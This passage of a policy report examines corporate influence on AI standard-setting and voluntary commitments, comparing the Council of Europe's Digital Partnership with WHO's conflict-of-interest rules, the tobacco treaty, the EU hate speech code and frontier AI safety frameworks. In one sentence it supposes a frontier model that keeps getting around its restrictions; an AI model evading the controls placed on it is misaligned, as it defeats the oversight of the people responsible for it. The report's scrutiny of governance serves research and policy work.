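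The Commission also examined the international standard and ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its objective differed from the AI Act's. On 14 October 2026 the EU instead gave legal effect to a separate European standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). It was the first standard to receive this status under the Act. A provider of high-risk AI that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements.

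This case meets Carpenter and Moss's first requirement because the AI Act provides a way to measure the public interest. Some evidence also points to intent and action by companies, though it comes largely from an anonymous source. But the companies did not get the text they are said to have wanted, so their attempt at influence seems to have mostly failed. The delay may still have done harm, particularly to smaller firms waiting to learn how to comply. Some of the group's interviewees suspected large companies of causing delays on purpose but offered no proof.

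The best-known case at an intergovernmental body is from 2019, when the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, from leaked documents, that companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. LiCAS News reported that human rights lawyers considered the proposals closer to policy recommendations than technical specifications, and that one draft required systems to store facial data. The proposals matter because developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy.

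The Chinese companies probably chose the ITU deliberately. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* notes that European and North American companies participate heavily in other standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, and that the ITU gives China a chance to use its influence. Because China Telecom is state-owned, this may be more a case of one government and its companies working together to win over other governments than of an industry capturing governments.

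The leaked documents are good evidence that the companies were present and of what they wanted. But companies that belong to an ITU sector may submit proposals, and a proposal is not yet a standard. To show influence, a researcher would have to trace each proposal into an adopted text, and to show harm, find a country that bought or used surveillance systems differently because of that text. According to a Carnegie Endowment study cited by LiCAS News, Chinese firms were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries while the standards were still drafts, so the standards cannot have caused those sales.

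The European case also lacks direct evidence of harm. Shrishak worries that a company could follow every step in a standard for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates. This is plausible because many standards prescribe a process rather than a result. But the first AI Act standard took legal effect only in October 2026, so it is too early to know how systems built under it will perform.

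### The case for company expertise

Excluding companies also has risks. A committee without engineers might require a developer to explain exactly why a language model gave each of its answers, which nobody can yet do reliably. Companies would ignore the rule or produce explanations that mean little, and regulators would waste time checking those explanations. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, since these would exclude every provider of AI systems.

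The model of biased advice gives this argument some support. If the committee let the firm choose the testing interval, the firm would make it too long by its bias, b, and the committee's loss would be b². With a bias of 0.05, the loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.016 when the committee relies on the firm's vague advice. Letting the firm decide is better than choosing without any information until the bias reaches about 0.29. So when a company's interests are close to the public's, a committee can lose more by distrusting the company than by letting it write the rule. But a committee rarely knows how large the bias is, and the bias is likely to be largest where a standard would cost the company most.

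Companies also disagree with each other. A small developer may want clear requirements that a large rival would prefer to keep vague. In JTC 21, an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. Groups other than technology companies can also capture a rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law, education and health care, might try to steer a regulator in their favour. A committee that excluded only technology companies would still hear from those groups.

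None of this requires giving companies control of the wording, but a committee that asks companies for test results or comments needs people who can judge the answers. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements. CAI had a very small secretariat and depended much more on the experts that governments brought.

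## Rules that limit company influence

A committee can use companies' knowledge without letting them control what it writes, but it needs rules about whom it admits, what money it accepts and what it publishes. The World Health Organization (WHO) was the first UN agency to adopt a comprehensive set of such rules, as Leung and Casswell note in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* (2021). WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) covers companies, non-profits, foundations and universities.

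### How WHO screens a company

According to WHO's staff manual, a unit that wants to work with a company starts the process by checking that the project would serve the organisation's interests. The unit then asks the company for its founding documents, the names of its board members, its sources of funding and a signed statement about any links to the tobacco or arms industries. It also writes a note on the project's aims, roles and budget.

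A designated staff member then carries out a simplified check or, if the risk looks high, refers the proposal to a specialist unit. The manual lists work on norms and standards as an example of high risk. The full check has two parts. For due diligence, staff compare what the company has told them with media reports, legal records and commercial databases. For the risk assessment, they consider whether the particular project might give the company undue influence, an advantage over competitors or a better image than it deserves.

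WHO should go ahead with a partnership only if the benefits to public health outweigh the remaining risks and the cost of managing the relationship. The specialists only give a recommendation. The manager of the unit that proposed the project makes the final decision, so the person weighing the risks may be the one who wanted the partnership.

The rules are stricter for policies, norms and standards. The framework counts gathering information and preparing a text as part of this work, so its protections apply before anyone writes a first draft. WHO may consult companies or invite them to a hearing, where they present evidence and answer questions but do not join a debate. It should publish what they submit "wherever possible". Companies take no part in decisions, and WHO may not use their money for normative work or accept staff on loan from them. Companies need the Director-General's written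 permission to use WHO's emblem, whereas the Council of Europe's letters grant use of its logo in advance.

WHO also treats business associations as part of the private sector, even if they make no profit themselves, and it can do the same with a non-profit that companies control. ICC would count as a business body under these rules, whereas the Council of Europe lists it under civil society.

Associations and foundations that work with WHO over the long term can apply for "official relations", which let them attend meetings of its governing bodies. They must agree a three-year plan and report on it annually, and WHO's Executive Board reviews each organisation every three years. If one breaks the rules, WHO can respond with anything from a reminder to ending the relationship.

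### What evaluations of the framework found

Leung and Casswell examined how WHO applied the framework to its plan for reducing harmful drinking. Organisations with known links to the alcohol industry made 43 of the 189 submissions to WHO's online consultation in 2019 and 63 of 251 in 2020. WHO asked participants about funding from the alcohol industry but not about ties to tobacco or arms companies, although the framework forbids engagement with both industries. In the 2020 round, 21 submissions came from think tanks in the Atlas Network. The network's annual reports for 2016 and 2018 showed funding from British American Tobacco. WHO held a virtual meeting with alcohol companies in 2021 and published the agenda, but no minutes or list of participants. Leung and Casswell found no alcohol industry body among the 218 profiles in WHO's public register.

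The study relies on public documents, so WHO may have made checks that it did not publish. The study shows lapses in procedure and isn't meant to show that the industry changed the plan. One debatable example is the brewer AB InBev, which the study counts as linked to tobacco because the parent company of Philip Morris USA owned 10% of its shares. WHO did ask about tobacco and arms ties in its third consultation, which began in July 2021, five years after it adopted the framework.

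An evaluation that WHO commissioned in 2019 found that the problem went beyond alcohol. *Engagement with NSAs*, a briefing by the campaign network People's Health Movement, quotes the evaluation's finding that staff were applying the framework in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner". The causes included too few resources and a perception that senior managers had initially given little support.

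The simplified check may be another weak point. Third World Network, an advocacy group, objected that the framework let units classify a project as low-risk but did not list what qualified. WHO (2019) later reported that it had expanded the scope of this check. The expansion saves staff time, but the specialists see fewer proposals.

Other critics object to how WHO defines a conflict of interest. Baby Milk Action's *Evaluation of WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors* (2019) argues that WHO confuses conflicts within an institution with conflicts between institutions. A food company that opposes a limit on sugar is pursuing its own interest, whereas WHO would have a conflict of interest if it depended on that company's money while setting the limit. Staff who miss this difference may scrutinise the company and overlook WHO's dependence on it. Rodwin's *WHO's Attempt to Navigate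 Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) makes a similar criticism of WHO's guidance to governments on nutrition programmes, arguing that it lets them accept a partnership because its benefits exceed its risks, without a separate check for conflicts.

Less evidence supports the opposite complaint, that such rules deter useful cooperation. The 2019 evaluation recorded a perception among staff that WHO was "increasingly paralysed", but they were referring to its resolutions and rules in general. An expert committee that oversees the framework has said it should be an "enabler" of work with companies. This shows that the committee was worried, but its statement does not identify any project that WHO lost. NCD Alliance's *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026) expressed concern about a growing number of proposals involving companies. The rules have evidently not deterred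 companies, although WHO's financial difficulties may also have made it keener to work with them.

### The tobacco model

Article 5.3 of WHO's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", as WHO quotes it. In November 2008 the treaty's parties adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

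Under the guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only as much as regulating them requires, and should do so openly. Governments should also reject partnerships and non-binding agreements with the industry, according to ASH's *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3 Toolkit*. A tobacco company could therefore not have an arrangement like the Digital Partnership, however it was worded. But governments should still require the industry to supply the information they need, so regulators can get company data even under this model.

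Some countries have put parts of Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) into law. Global Tobacco Index's *WHO FCTC Implementation of Article 5.3* lists a 2010 Honduran law under the rejection of partnerships and non-binding agreements, and 2016 Ghanaian regulations under limits on contact with the tobacco industry.

Governments' compliance is uneven. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), a review by civil society groups, found that scores had worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34. New Zealand fell from second place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, according to the Public Health Communication Centre, which links the fall to events such as the repeal of strict tobacco measures and a tax cut on heated tobacco. According to Assunta and Dela Rosa's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025), governments named industry interference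 as their main challenge in the treaty's 2025 progress report.

Campaigners compile the index, and officials may report more interference partly because they have learned from Article 5.3 to look for it. This evidence does not show how much influence the industry would have had without the rule, but New Zealand's fall suggests that the protection depends heavily on which government is in power.

The comparison between tobacco and technology companies holds for many methods of influence. Companies in both industries know more about their products than regulators do, can speak through associations and think tanks, and may offer voluntary commitments to avoid binding rules. The comparison is weaker for the underlying conflict. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so a successful tobacco policy shrinks the industry, but a developer can obey a rule on testing AI systems for discrimination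 and still sell them. Governments also rely on technology companies for much of their computing, and the "AI industry" would be hard to define because banks and hospitals build AI systems too.

Governments could decide question by question how much influence to allow a company. A company that sells only live facial recognition is in much the same position as a tobacco company when governments are considering a ban on the technology in public places. But the same company might give useful and fairly harmless advice on the format of a test report. WHO's framework already has a middle category, which calls for "particular caution" with companies whose activities harm health, such as alcohol producers, without excluding them.

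### Guidance from the UN and the Council of Europe

The UN's general guidelines on cooperation with business, first issued in 2000 and revised in 2009 and 2015, are looser than WHO's framework. Under them, UN bodies should protect their independence, be open about partnerships, avoid giving any company an unfair advantage and refuse to work with companies complicit in human rights abuses. The guidelines leave much of the checking to each body, and they cover partnerships in general more than the drafting of standards. They do not bind the Council of Europe, which is not part of the UN.

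The published rules of the Council of Europe's Digital Partnership include no comparable framework for companies. The nearest equivalent is the organisation's *Guidance Note on Civil Society Participation in the Intergovernmental Work* (2024), which covers the involvement of campaigners and other citizens. The note encourages committees to hold timely public consultations, give participants feedback and, where appropriate, include civil society throughout the drafting of a legal instrument. The organisation's steering committee on democracy adopted the note on 30 October 2024 and asked the ministers only to "take note" of it (Council of Europe, 2024).

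The note distinguishes civil participation from "lobbying in relation to business interests" but gives committees no test for telling them apart. It counts professional organisations as civil society and does not require applicants to disclose their funding. CDNET's mandate relies on this note for admitting observers, which may help explain how a business association came to sit with digital rights groups. The note's proposals are modest, and even these may not change much. Hummel writes in *The reinforcement of the relations of the Council of Europe* that similar ideas have appeared in the organisation's documents over the past decade and need "more consistent follow-up".

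### A checklist for the Digital Partnership

The table compares the Digital Partnership with WHO's framework on seven safeguards. "Absent" means the partnership's published terms do not include the safeguard. "Undocumented" means the Council of Europe may apply the safeguard internally but has not published it.

| Safeguard | WHO's framework | Digital Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Due diligence and risk assessment | Undocumented: member states' delegations hear about candidates, but there are no published criteria |
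| Published agreements | Three-year plans of bodies in official relations | Present: the common annex and the list of partners are public |
| Published comments | "Wherever possible" | Absent: a committee may publish comments but does not have to |
| Balanced seats | No quota, but companies take no part in decisions | Absent: no ratio between companies and civil society |
| Separation of funding from drafting | No company money for normative work | Undocumented: the annex does not mention money |
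| Independent review | Oversight by member states, and an outside evaluation in 2019 | Absent: the parties assess the arrangement themselves |
| Expiry | Review of official relations every three years | Absent: the letters have no end date |

Only one safeguard is clearly present, and the newer agreements with Google and Microsoft weaken it because their texts are not public. On funding, the Council of Europe lists an official dinner on cross-border data flows that Microsoft organised in January 2020, two months after the company attended CAHAI's first plenary. There is no sign that the dinner affected any text. But a partner may offer hospitality to an organisation while observing one of its drafting committees, and the annex does not require the partner to declare that hospitality.

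The committees' mandates partly make up for the letters' lack of an expiry date. They run for about two years, so the Council of Europe could drop partner companies from CDNET without expelling anyone. An end date in the letters would work the same way, and each partner would have to explain why the arrangement should continue.

The missing safeguards differ greatly in how much work they require. WHO struggled to apply its framework partly because it lacked resources, and the Council of Europe's AI committee has had very few staff, so a rule requiring full due diligence on every partner might seldom be followed. Publishing comments, requiring a one-page declaration of interests and setting an end date would take very little staff time, so the organisation could sensibly start with those.

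### What closed drafting gains and loses

As a blunter safeguard, CAI closed its drafting group to observers. This excluded companies, but also the campaign groups that could have spotted a concession to industry and objected in time. Companies can still lobby the ministries that instruct the delegates, so closing the group does little to protect a text when governments are close to the industry.

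A committee could let companies give evidence at hearings modelled on WHO's, while public interest groups watched the drafting without speaking. It would then have to decide which group each observer belongs in, and the Atlas Network submissions show how hard that can be without full disclosure of funding. Governments might also move their real bargaining into private meetings.

Governments could also include civil society representatives in their own delegations, as the guidance note suggests. This could get a campaigner into a closed meeting, but the campaigner would probably have to follow the government's instructions and confidentiality rules.

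A simpler remedy would be a minimum period between publishing a clause and adopting it. If CAI had applied its 20-day notice for working papers to the late compromise on private companies, companies and their critics would have had the same chance to respond. This would have further delayed a treaty that was already overdue.

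## Whether companies do what they sign

In February 2024, eight signatories promised to apply UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a set of principles that 193 states had adopted in November 2021. They were Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, the mobile operators' association GSMA, and INNIT, a food technology company. Almost three years later, there appears to be no public account of whether any of them changed how it builds or uses AI. Some other voluntary agreements have led to tests and scores, which are better evidence of whether companies keep their promises.

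### What the eight promised UNESCO

The letter the eight companies signed is two pages long, and much of it consists of acknowledgements. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics*, the companies recognised risks such as discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks, and welcomed the commitments that states had made in the Recommendation. They agreed that due diligence was necessary to identify AI's adverse effects, and that measures to prevent or remedy them should be "in line with domestic legislation". They said testing before release was essential but not enough, and that they were "conscious of the need" for risk assessments afterwards. Their specific commitment was to collaborate with UNESCO on ethical and responsible AI.

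It is hard to see how a company could clearly break this promise, because the letter, as Media Rights Agenda describes it, sets no deadline, names no products and does not require anyone to publish test results. GSMA's signature is especially hard to assess, since an association cannot commit hundreds of mobile operators to changing their AI systems.

In law, the letter almost certainly compels nothing. The Recommendation that the companies promised to apply is not binding even on the states that adopted it, and the letter is probably too vague to have any force under consumer law. The publicity made the agreement sound much stronger. UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, said that it "compels the companies to fully play their role in guaranteeing human rights". UN News' *World News in Brief* shortened this to "compels companies to fully guarantee human rights", and TRT World's *Microsoft,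 Mastercard among tech firms that vow to build 'more ethical' AI* reported that the deal "obliges the signatories" to do so.

### What UNESCO and the companies have reported since

UNESCO also has a Business Council for Ethics of AI, co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica. Its tasks are to strengthen technical skills in AI ethics, to help design and carry out the Recommendation's ethical impact assessment, and to contribute to "intelligent regional regulations". The last task involves companies in discussing future rules as well as applying existing principles. When Salesforce joined, UNESCO announced that the company had committed to sharing good practice, running awareness campaigns and conducting impact assessments. Outsiders could check whether it conducted the assessments, but the announcement does not specify how many it would conduct, which products they would cover or whether anyone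 would publish them.

The council has continued to grow. Quanam, a Uruguayan technology company, lists Grupo Bimbo and Telstra among the council's members, alongside Salesforce and Lenovo. A national chapter in Uruguay, led by the country's chamber of information technologies, planned to work on business practice and technical skills during 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council*. In July 2026, UNESCO and LG AI Research launched a nine-hour online course on AI ethics, which FE News' *UNESCO launches first free course on Coursera* describes as available in 11 languages. The course shows that LG AI Research has collaborated with UNESCO, as it promised, but not how the company tests its own models.

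*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest study of company practice linked to the Recommendation and covers 2,972 companies. A language model searched their public documents for explicit statements about AI governance, analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the results. About 44% reported an AI strategy, but only 13% said they followed a formal governance framework. About 72% reported no impact assessment for AI, and 7% reported one on human rights. Only 12% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.

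The study counts what companies disclose, so a firm that tests its systems carefully but publishes nothing looks the same as one that does no tests. Telefónica appears in several case studies of good practice, but the study presents its results only in aggregate, so readers cannot compare the eight signatories with similar companies that did not sign. That comparison would be the most useful one for judging the 2024 agreement.

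One result suggests that UNESCO's Recommendation has little influence on companies. Of the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, 12% a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and 10% standards from ISO and IEC. The Recommendation, which the study also looked for, ranked below all three, so at most about 40 of the 2,972 companies can have cited it. Some may apply its principles without naming it, but few cited it even in a survey that UNESCO helped to design.

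### The G7 code: companies describe themselves

In 2023 the G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. They later asked the OECD to find ways to "monitor the voluntary application" of the code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). In response, the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 in which organisations describe their own practices.

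The first 19 responses appeared in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the first round produced 25 in total, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, NTT and Fujitsu took part, as did advisory firms and research and educational institutions. The reports cover risk identification and management, internal AI governance, disclosure, the marking of AI-generated content, and safety research. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of them and found that approaches to identifying and evaluating risk varied widely, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated tests, including deliberate attacks on their own systems.

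Participants told the OECD that preparing the reports had helped them coordinate internally. This is plausible, since a company has to find out who is responsible for each answer. But the OECD publishes the answers without auditing or scoring them. A reader can see that a company says it tests its models before release, but cannot tell whether it tested a particular model or what it did about the results.

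The second version of the questionnaire, released in May 2026, is meant to attract a broader range of organisations. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's 100 largest companies respond to AI risks, calls it an improvement but notes that it still does not ask which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could complete a report without naming any risk. The study found the same problem in what companies publish elsewhere. Of the 100, 71 reported at least one safeguard, but they rarely linked it to a specific risk. Without that link, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has the right safeguards.

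### The EU hate speech code: outsiders test the promise

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code with the European Commission in May 2016. They promised to review most valid notices about illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content "if necessary". Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and others joined later.

The Commission tested this promise with the help of civil society groups and some public bodies. For about six weeks in each round, these organisations looked for posts they considered illegal under national law and reported them to the platforms. They sent some notices through the tools available to any user and others through channels reserved for trusted organisations. They recorded how quickly each platform responded and whether it removed the post. In the first round, 12 organisations in nine countries sent 600 notices. By the seventh, in 2022,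 36 organisations in 21 countries were sending more than 3,600.

| Results published | Notices assessed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The companies missed their 24-hour target in the first round, barely met it in the second and met it in every round after that. They were much slower by 2022, but their 64% still met the target, which required only a majority. The removal rate attracted more attention, but the companies had never promised a particular rate. They had agreed to remove illegal content, and the groups that reported posts could be wrong about the law. A removal rate of 64% therefore does not mean that platforms wrongly left up the other 36%. The tests also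 did not measure how often platforms removed lawful posts, which a company might do more often to improve its score.

Even with these limits, people outside the companies chose the test cases for the rounds, used the same method on every platform and published results by company. UNESCO's agreement and the G7 questionnaire do not give the public this kind of information. Removal rates differed widely under the same code. In 2022 YouTube removed about 90% of the content reported to it and Twitter about 45%.

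A revised code replaced the old one in January 2025, and the Commission tied it to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Signing is still voluntary, but very large platforms must undergo independent audits that cover the codes they have joined. Following the code can also help them show that they are reducing risks as the law requires. Signatories now promise to meet a higher target, reviewing at least two-thirds of notices from designated monitoring groups within 24 hours. The companies as a group would have narrowly missed this target in 2022.

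### The White House commitments: researchers score public evidence

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their models and on public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House created no system to monitor what the companies did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside check by turning the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions.

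They asked, for example, whether a company had external experts attack its models to find weaknesses, and whether it limited staff access to a model's weights, the numerical values needed to copy the model. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

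The average score in the study was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had only about five months to act. The study covered only two of UNESCO's eight signatories, Microsoft (73%) and Salesforce (50%). Their scores concern promises other than those made to UNESCO, but they are among the few published measurements of how any of the eight treats a voluntary commitment on AI.

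Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, while its results section gives 23%. The figures differ because Palantir counts as 0% in one calculation and 100% in the other. This score is also the most likely to mislead, because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in public. The next-lowest score, 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, is harder to excuse, because a scheme that pays people to find flaws works only if they know about it.

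Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them got full marks automatically because they did not make models that generate images or audio. That added 13 percentage points to those companies' total scores. All 16 companies also received a point for belonging to a US government consortium on AI safety, whatever they did there. The average for what companies did because of their promises could therefore be well below 53%.

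Vague promises made the scoring harder. The companies had committed to "protecting children" without defining it, so the researchers gave a point for any constructive step. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies' own claims were also unreliable. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to find flaws, but it got no point because its documents did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

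### The Seoul commitments: many frameworks, weak contents

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made commitments on the most severe risks from advanced AI, and four more joined later. They promised to assess those risks, to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised that before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a framework explaining how they would do this.

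This last promise, to publish a framework, is easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Most of the eight were based outside China, but they included all three Chinese companies that the paper names as signatories.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that did exist against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

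Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, although banks and other industries offer many examples of such a post. Many companies left the most important decisions open in their frameworks, writing for example that they "may consider" pausing development. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

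These scores are low partly because the standard is high. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes stricter risk management, and drew their criteria from an earlier proposal that some of them had helped to write. A different group might have weighted the criteria differently. The scores are a year old, and companies may have revised their frameworks since. More importantly, the study rates what companies promised in writing, so a company's score doesn't show whether it kept its promises.

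Checking a company's conduct would require access to its records and staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) sets out three ways an outside reviewer could do it. The reviewer could grade each commitment as written, turn the commitments into a list of specific controls and check those, or rate how mature the company's processes are. Grading the commitments as written is simplest but leaves a lot to interpretation when the wording is vague. Controls are easier to follow and check, although a company that designs its own list could leave out the difficult ones.

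### What goes with better performance

The percentages from these exercises are not comparable. An average of 53% for the White House commitments and a median of 18% for the Seoul frameworks do not show that companies took the first set of promises three times as seriously.

| Agreement | Who measures | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO agreement, 2024 | Nobody, for individual signatories | None | None |
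| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | The companies themselves | Answers to a questionnaire | 25 reports in the first round, without scores |
| EU hate speech code, 2016 | Civil society groups and public bodies | Response to reported posts | Removal rose from 28% to 72%, then fell to 64% |
| White House commitments, 2023 | University researchers | Public evidence on 30 questions | Average of 53% |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A non-profit | Contents of frameworks, on 65 criteria | 12 of 20 companies published one; median score of 18% |

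Specific promises seem to help, mainly because outsiders can tell when a company has broken them. Twelve companies met the Seoul commitment to publish a framework, though they left much in them vague. But eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the White House commitment on rewards for reporting flaws, which was among the clearest. Where companies did well on a clear commitment, they often had other reasons to act. For instance, most companies that make image or audio models already helped run an industry standard for marking such content.

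The hate speech code is the best argument for outside testing and published scores. The removal rate more than doubled between the first and second rounds, within about six months of the Commission publishing poor results. The Commission kept testing and publishing results, which may be necessary to notice a decline, but performance still fell after 2020.

Legal pressure on the platforms also grew during these tests. In December 2016 the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned them to act quickly if they wanted to show that a voluntary approach could work. Germany then passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal content, which took effect in October 2017, shortly before the third round. The platforms may have improved because of the code, the German law, the threat of an EU law, or better software for detecting hate speech.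 Readers cannot separate these causes using the published averages. The set of platforms, countries and reported posts also changed from round to round, which may explain some of the rise and fall in the results.

The evidence on companies' reasons for following a framework is similar. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO argue that the popularity of the AI Act supports mandatory reporting, because almost half the companies that cite it operate outside the EU. But many of those companies sell to European customers and have to comply. Their answers show that companies pay attention to binding law, but not whether the existence of such law makes them keep their voluntary promises.

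California may provide a better test. Under a 2025 law, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write weaker ones. A researcher who looked only at compliance might report an improvement when companies had just promised less.

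Companies choose whether to sign, so it is hard to attribute their later behavior to signing. In the White House study, the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Signing or joining the forum early could have changed how these companies behaved. It is at least as likely that companies with large safety teams were more ready to join and sign, and had more documents to show. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories' existing practices matched the commitments better. Forum members also got some points for their membership, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

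To show that an agreement changed companies' conduct, a researcher would need to know what they did before signing and compare them over the same period with similar companies that did not sign. None of these exercises does this. UNESCO could come closest at little cost, because its study with the Thomson Reuters Foundation already has data on thousands of companies. It could publish the signatories' results and repeat the study each year, but without data from before 2024, it could measure only later changes.

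### The Council of Europe's missing assessments

The Council of Europe appears not to have published any of the regular assessments that its letters call for, including the joint review of 2019. The closest published document is the 2022 overview, which lists meetings, conferences and consultations but does not evaluate any partner's contribution. It also ends before most of the AI convention negotiations.

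Publishing the assessments would be useful, but the letters set no duties of conduct, so people could at most measure how much each partner took part.

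## Whether such agreements suit frontier developers

The Council of Europe wrote its letters for the internet and telecoms companies of 2017. Its partners do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which are frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). Both companies have signed other agreements on AI safety, as have Google and Microsoft, but national governments or the EU made those agreements, so they are comparisons rather than examples of partnership with an intergovernmental body. If such an agreement fails, a government can threaten a company with a law and the EU can fine it, but the Council of Europe can do neither.

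### What a standard for frontier AI would need

Suppose CDNET, the Council of Europe's AI committee, wanted to advise states on when a developer should stop training a model that keeps getting around its restrictions. Only a few companies hold the best evidence, which would come from tests of unreleased models and records of how developers use them internally. But the letters contain no confidentiality terms, and committee papers go to 46 governments and to the observers. A developer would be reckless to share detailed results on an unreleased model's hacking abilities that way. It would probably send a general description instead, the kind of vague advice that the model of biased experts predicts.

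A standard for frontier AI also has to keep up with the technology. More than four years passed between CAHAI's first meeting and the adoption of the AI convention, and developers released several generations of models in that time. The convention is still not in force. The letters need no ratification, but admitting a partner can take more than a year. Guidance such as HUDERIA is easier to update than a treaty, with or without company partners.

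Someone also has to check developers' claims. The letters do not provide for checks, and the Council of Europe has no laboratory in which to run a model. CDNET would have to take a company's word unless it used results from an institute with such a laboratory.

The letters can reach more companies than the AI convention. The United States has signed the convention without ratifying it, and China took no part in the negotiations, so the treaty may never apply to the companies that matter most. Any willing company can sign a letter, wherever it is based. But no company based in China has signed one, and a letter gives the organisation no influence over companies that do not sign.

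The last need is for people who can contradict the developers. The letters have few of the safeguards that WHO uses, and this matters more for frontier AI than for most subjects. When a telecoms operator gives a committee a doubtful figure, its rivals, its customers and university engineers can often spot the mistake. But a developer's rivals, and almost everyone else outside the company, do not know how its unreleased model behaves. More seats for civil society would help with questions of principle, such as how much risk is acceptable, but not with disputed facts about the model.

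### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

Thirteen independent experts, appointed as chairs and vice-chairs by the European Commission's AI Office, wrote the code. About 1,000 people took part, including academics, copyright holders, campaigners and staff of AI companies. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

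Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl complained that model providers had privileged access. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to ask their questions in very large online meetings. This difference stems partly from the Act, which allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and other companies may "support" the process.

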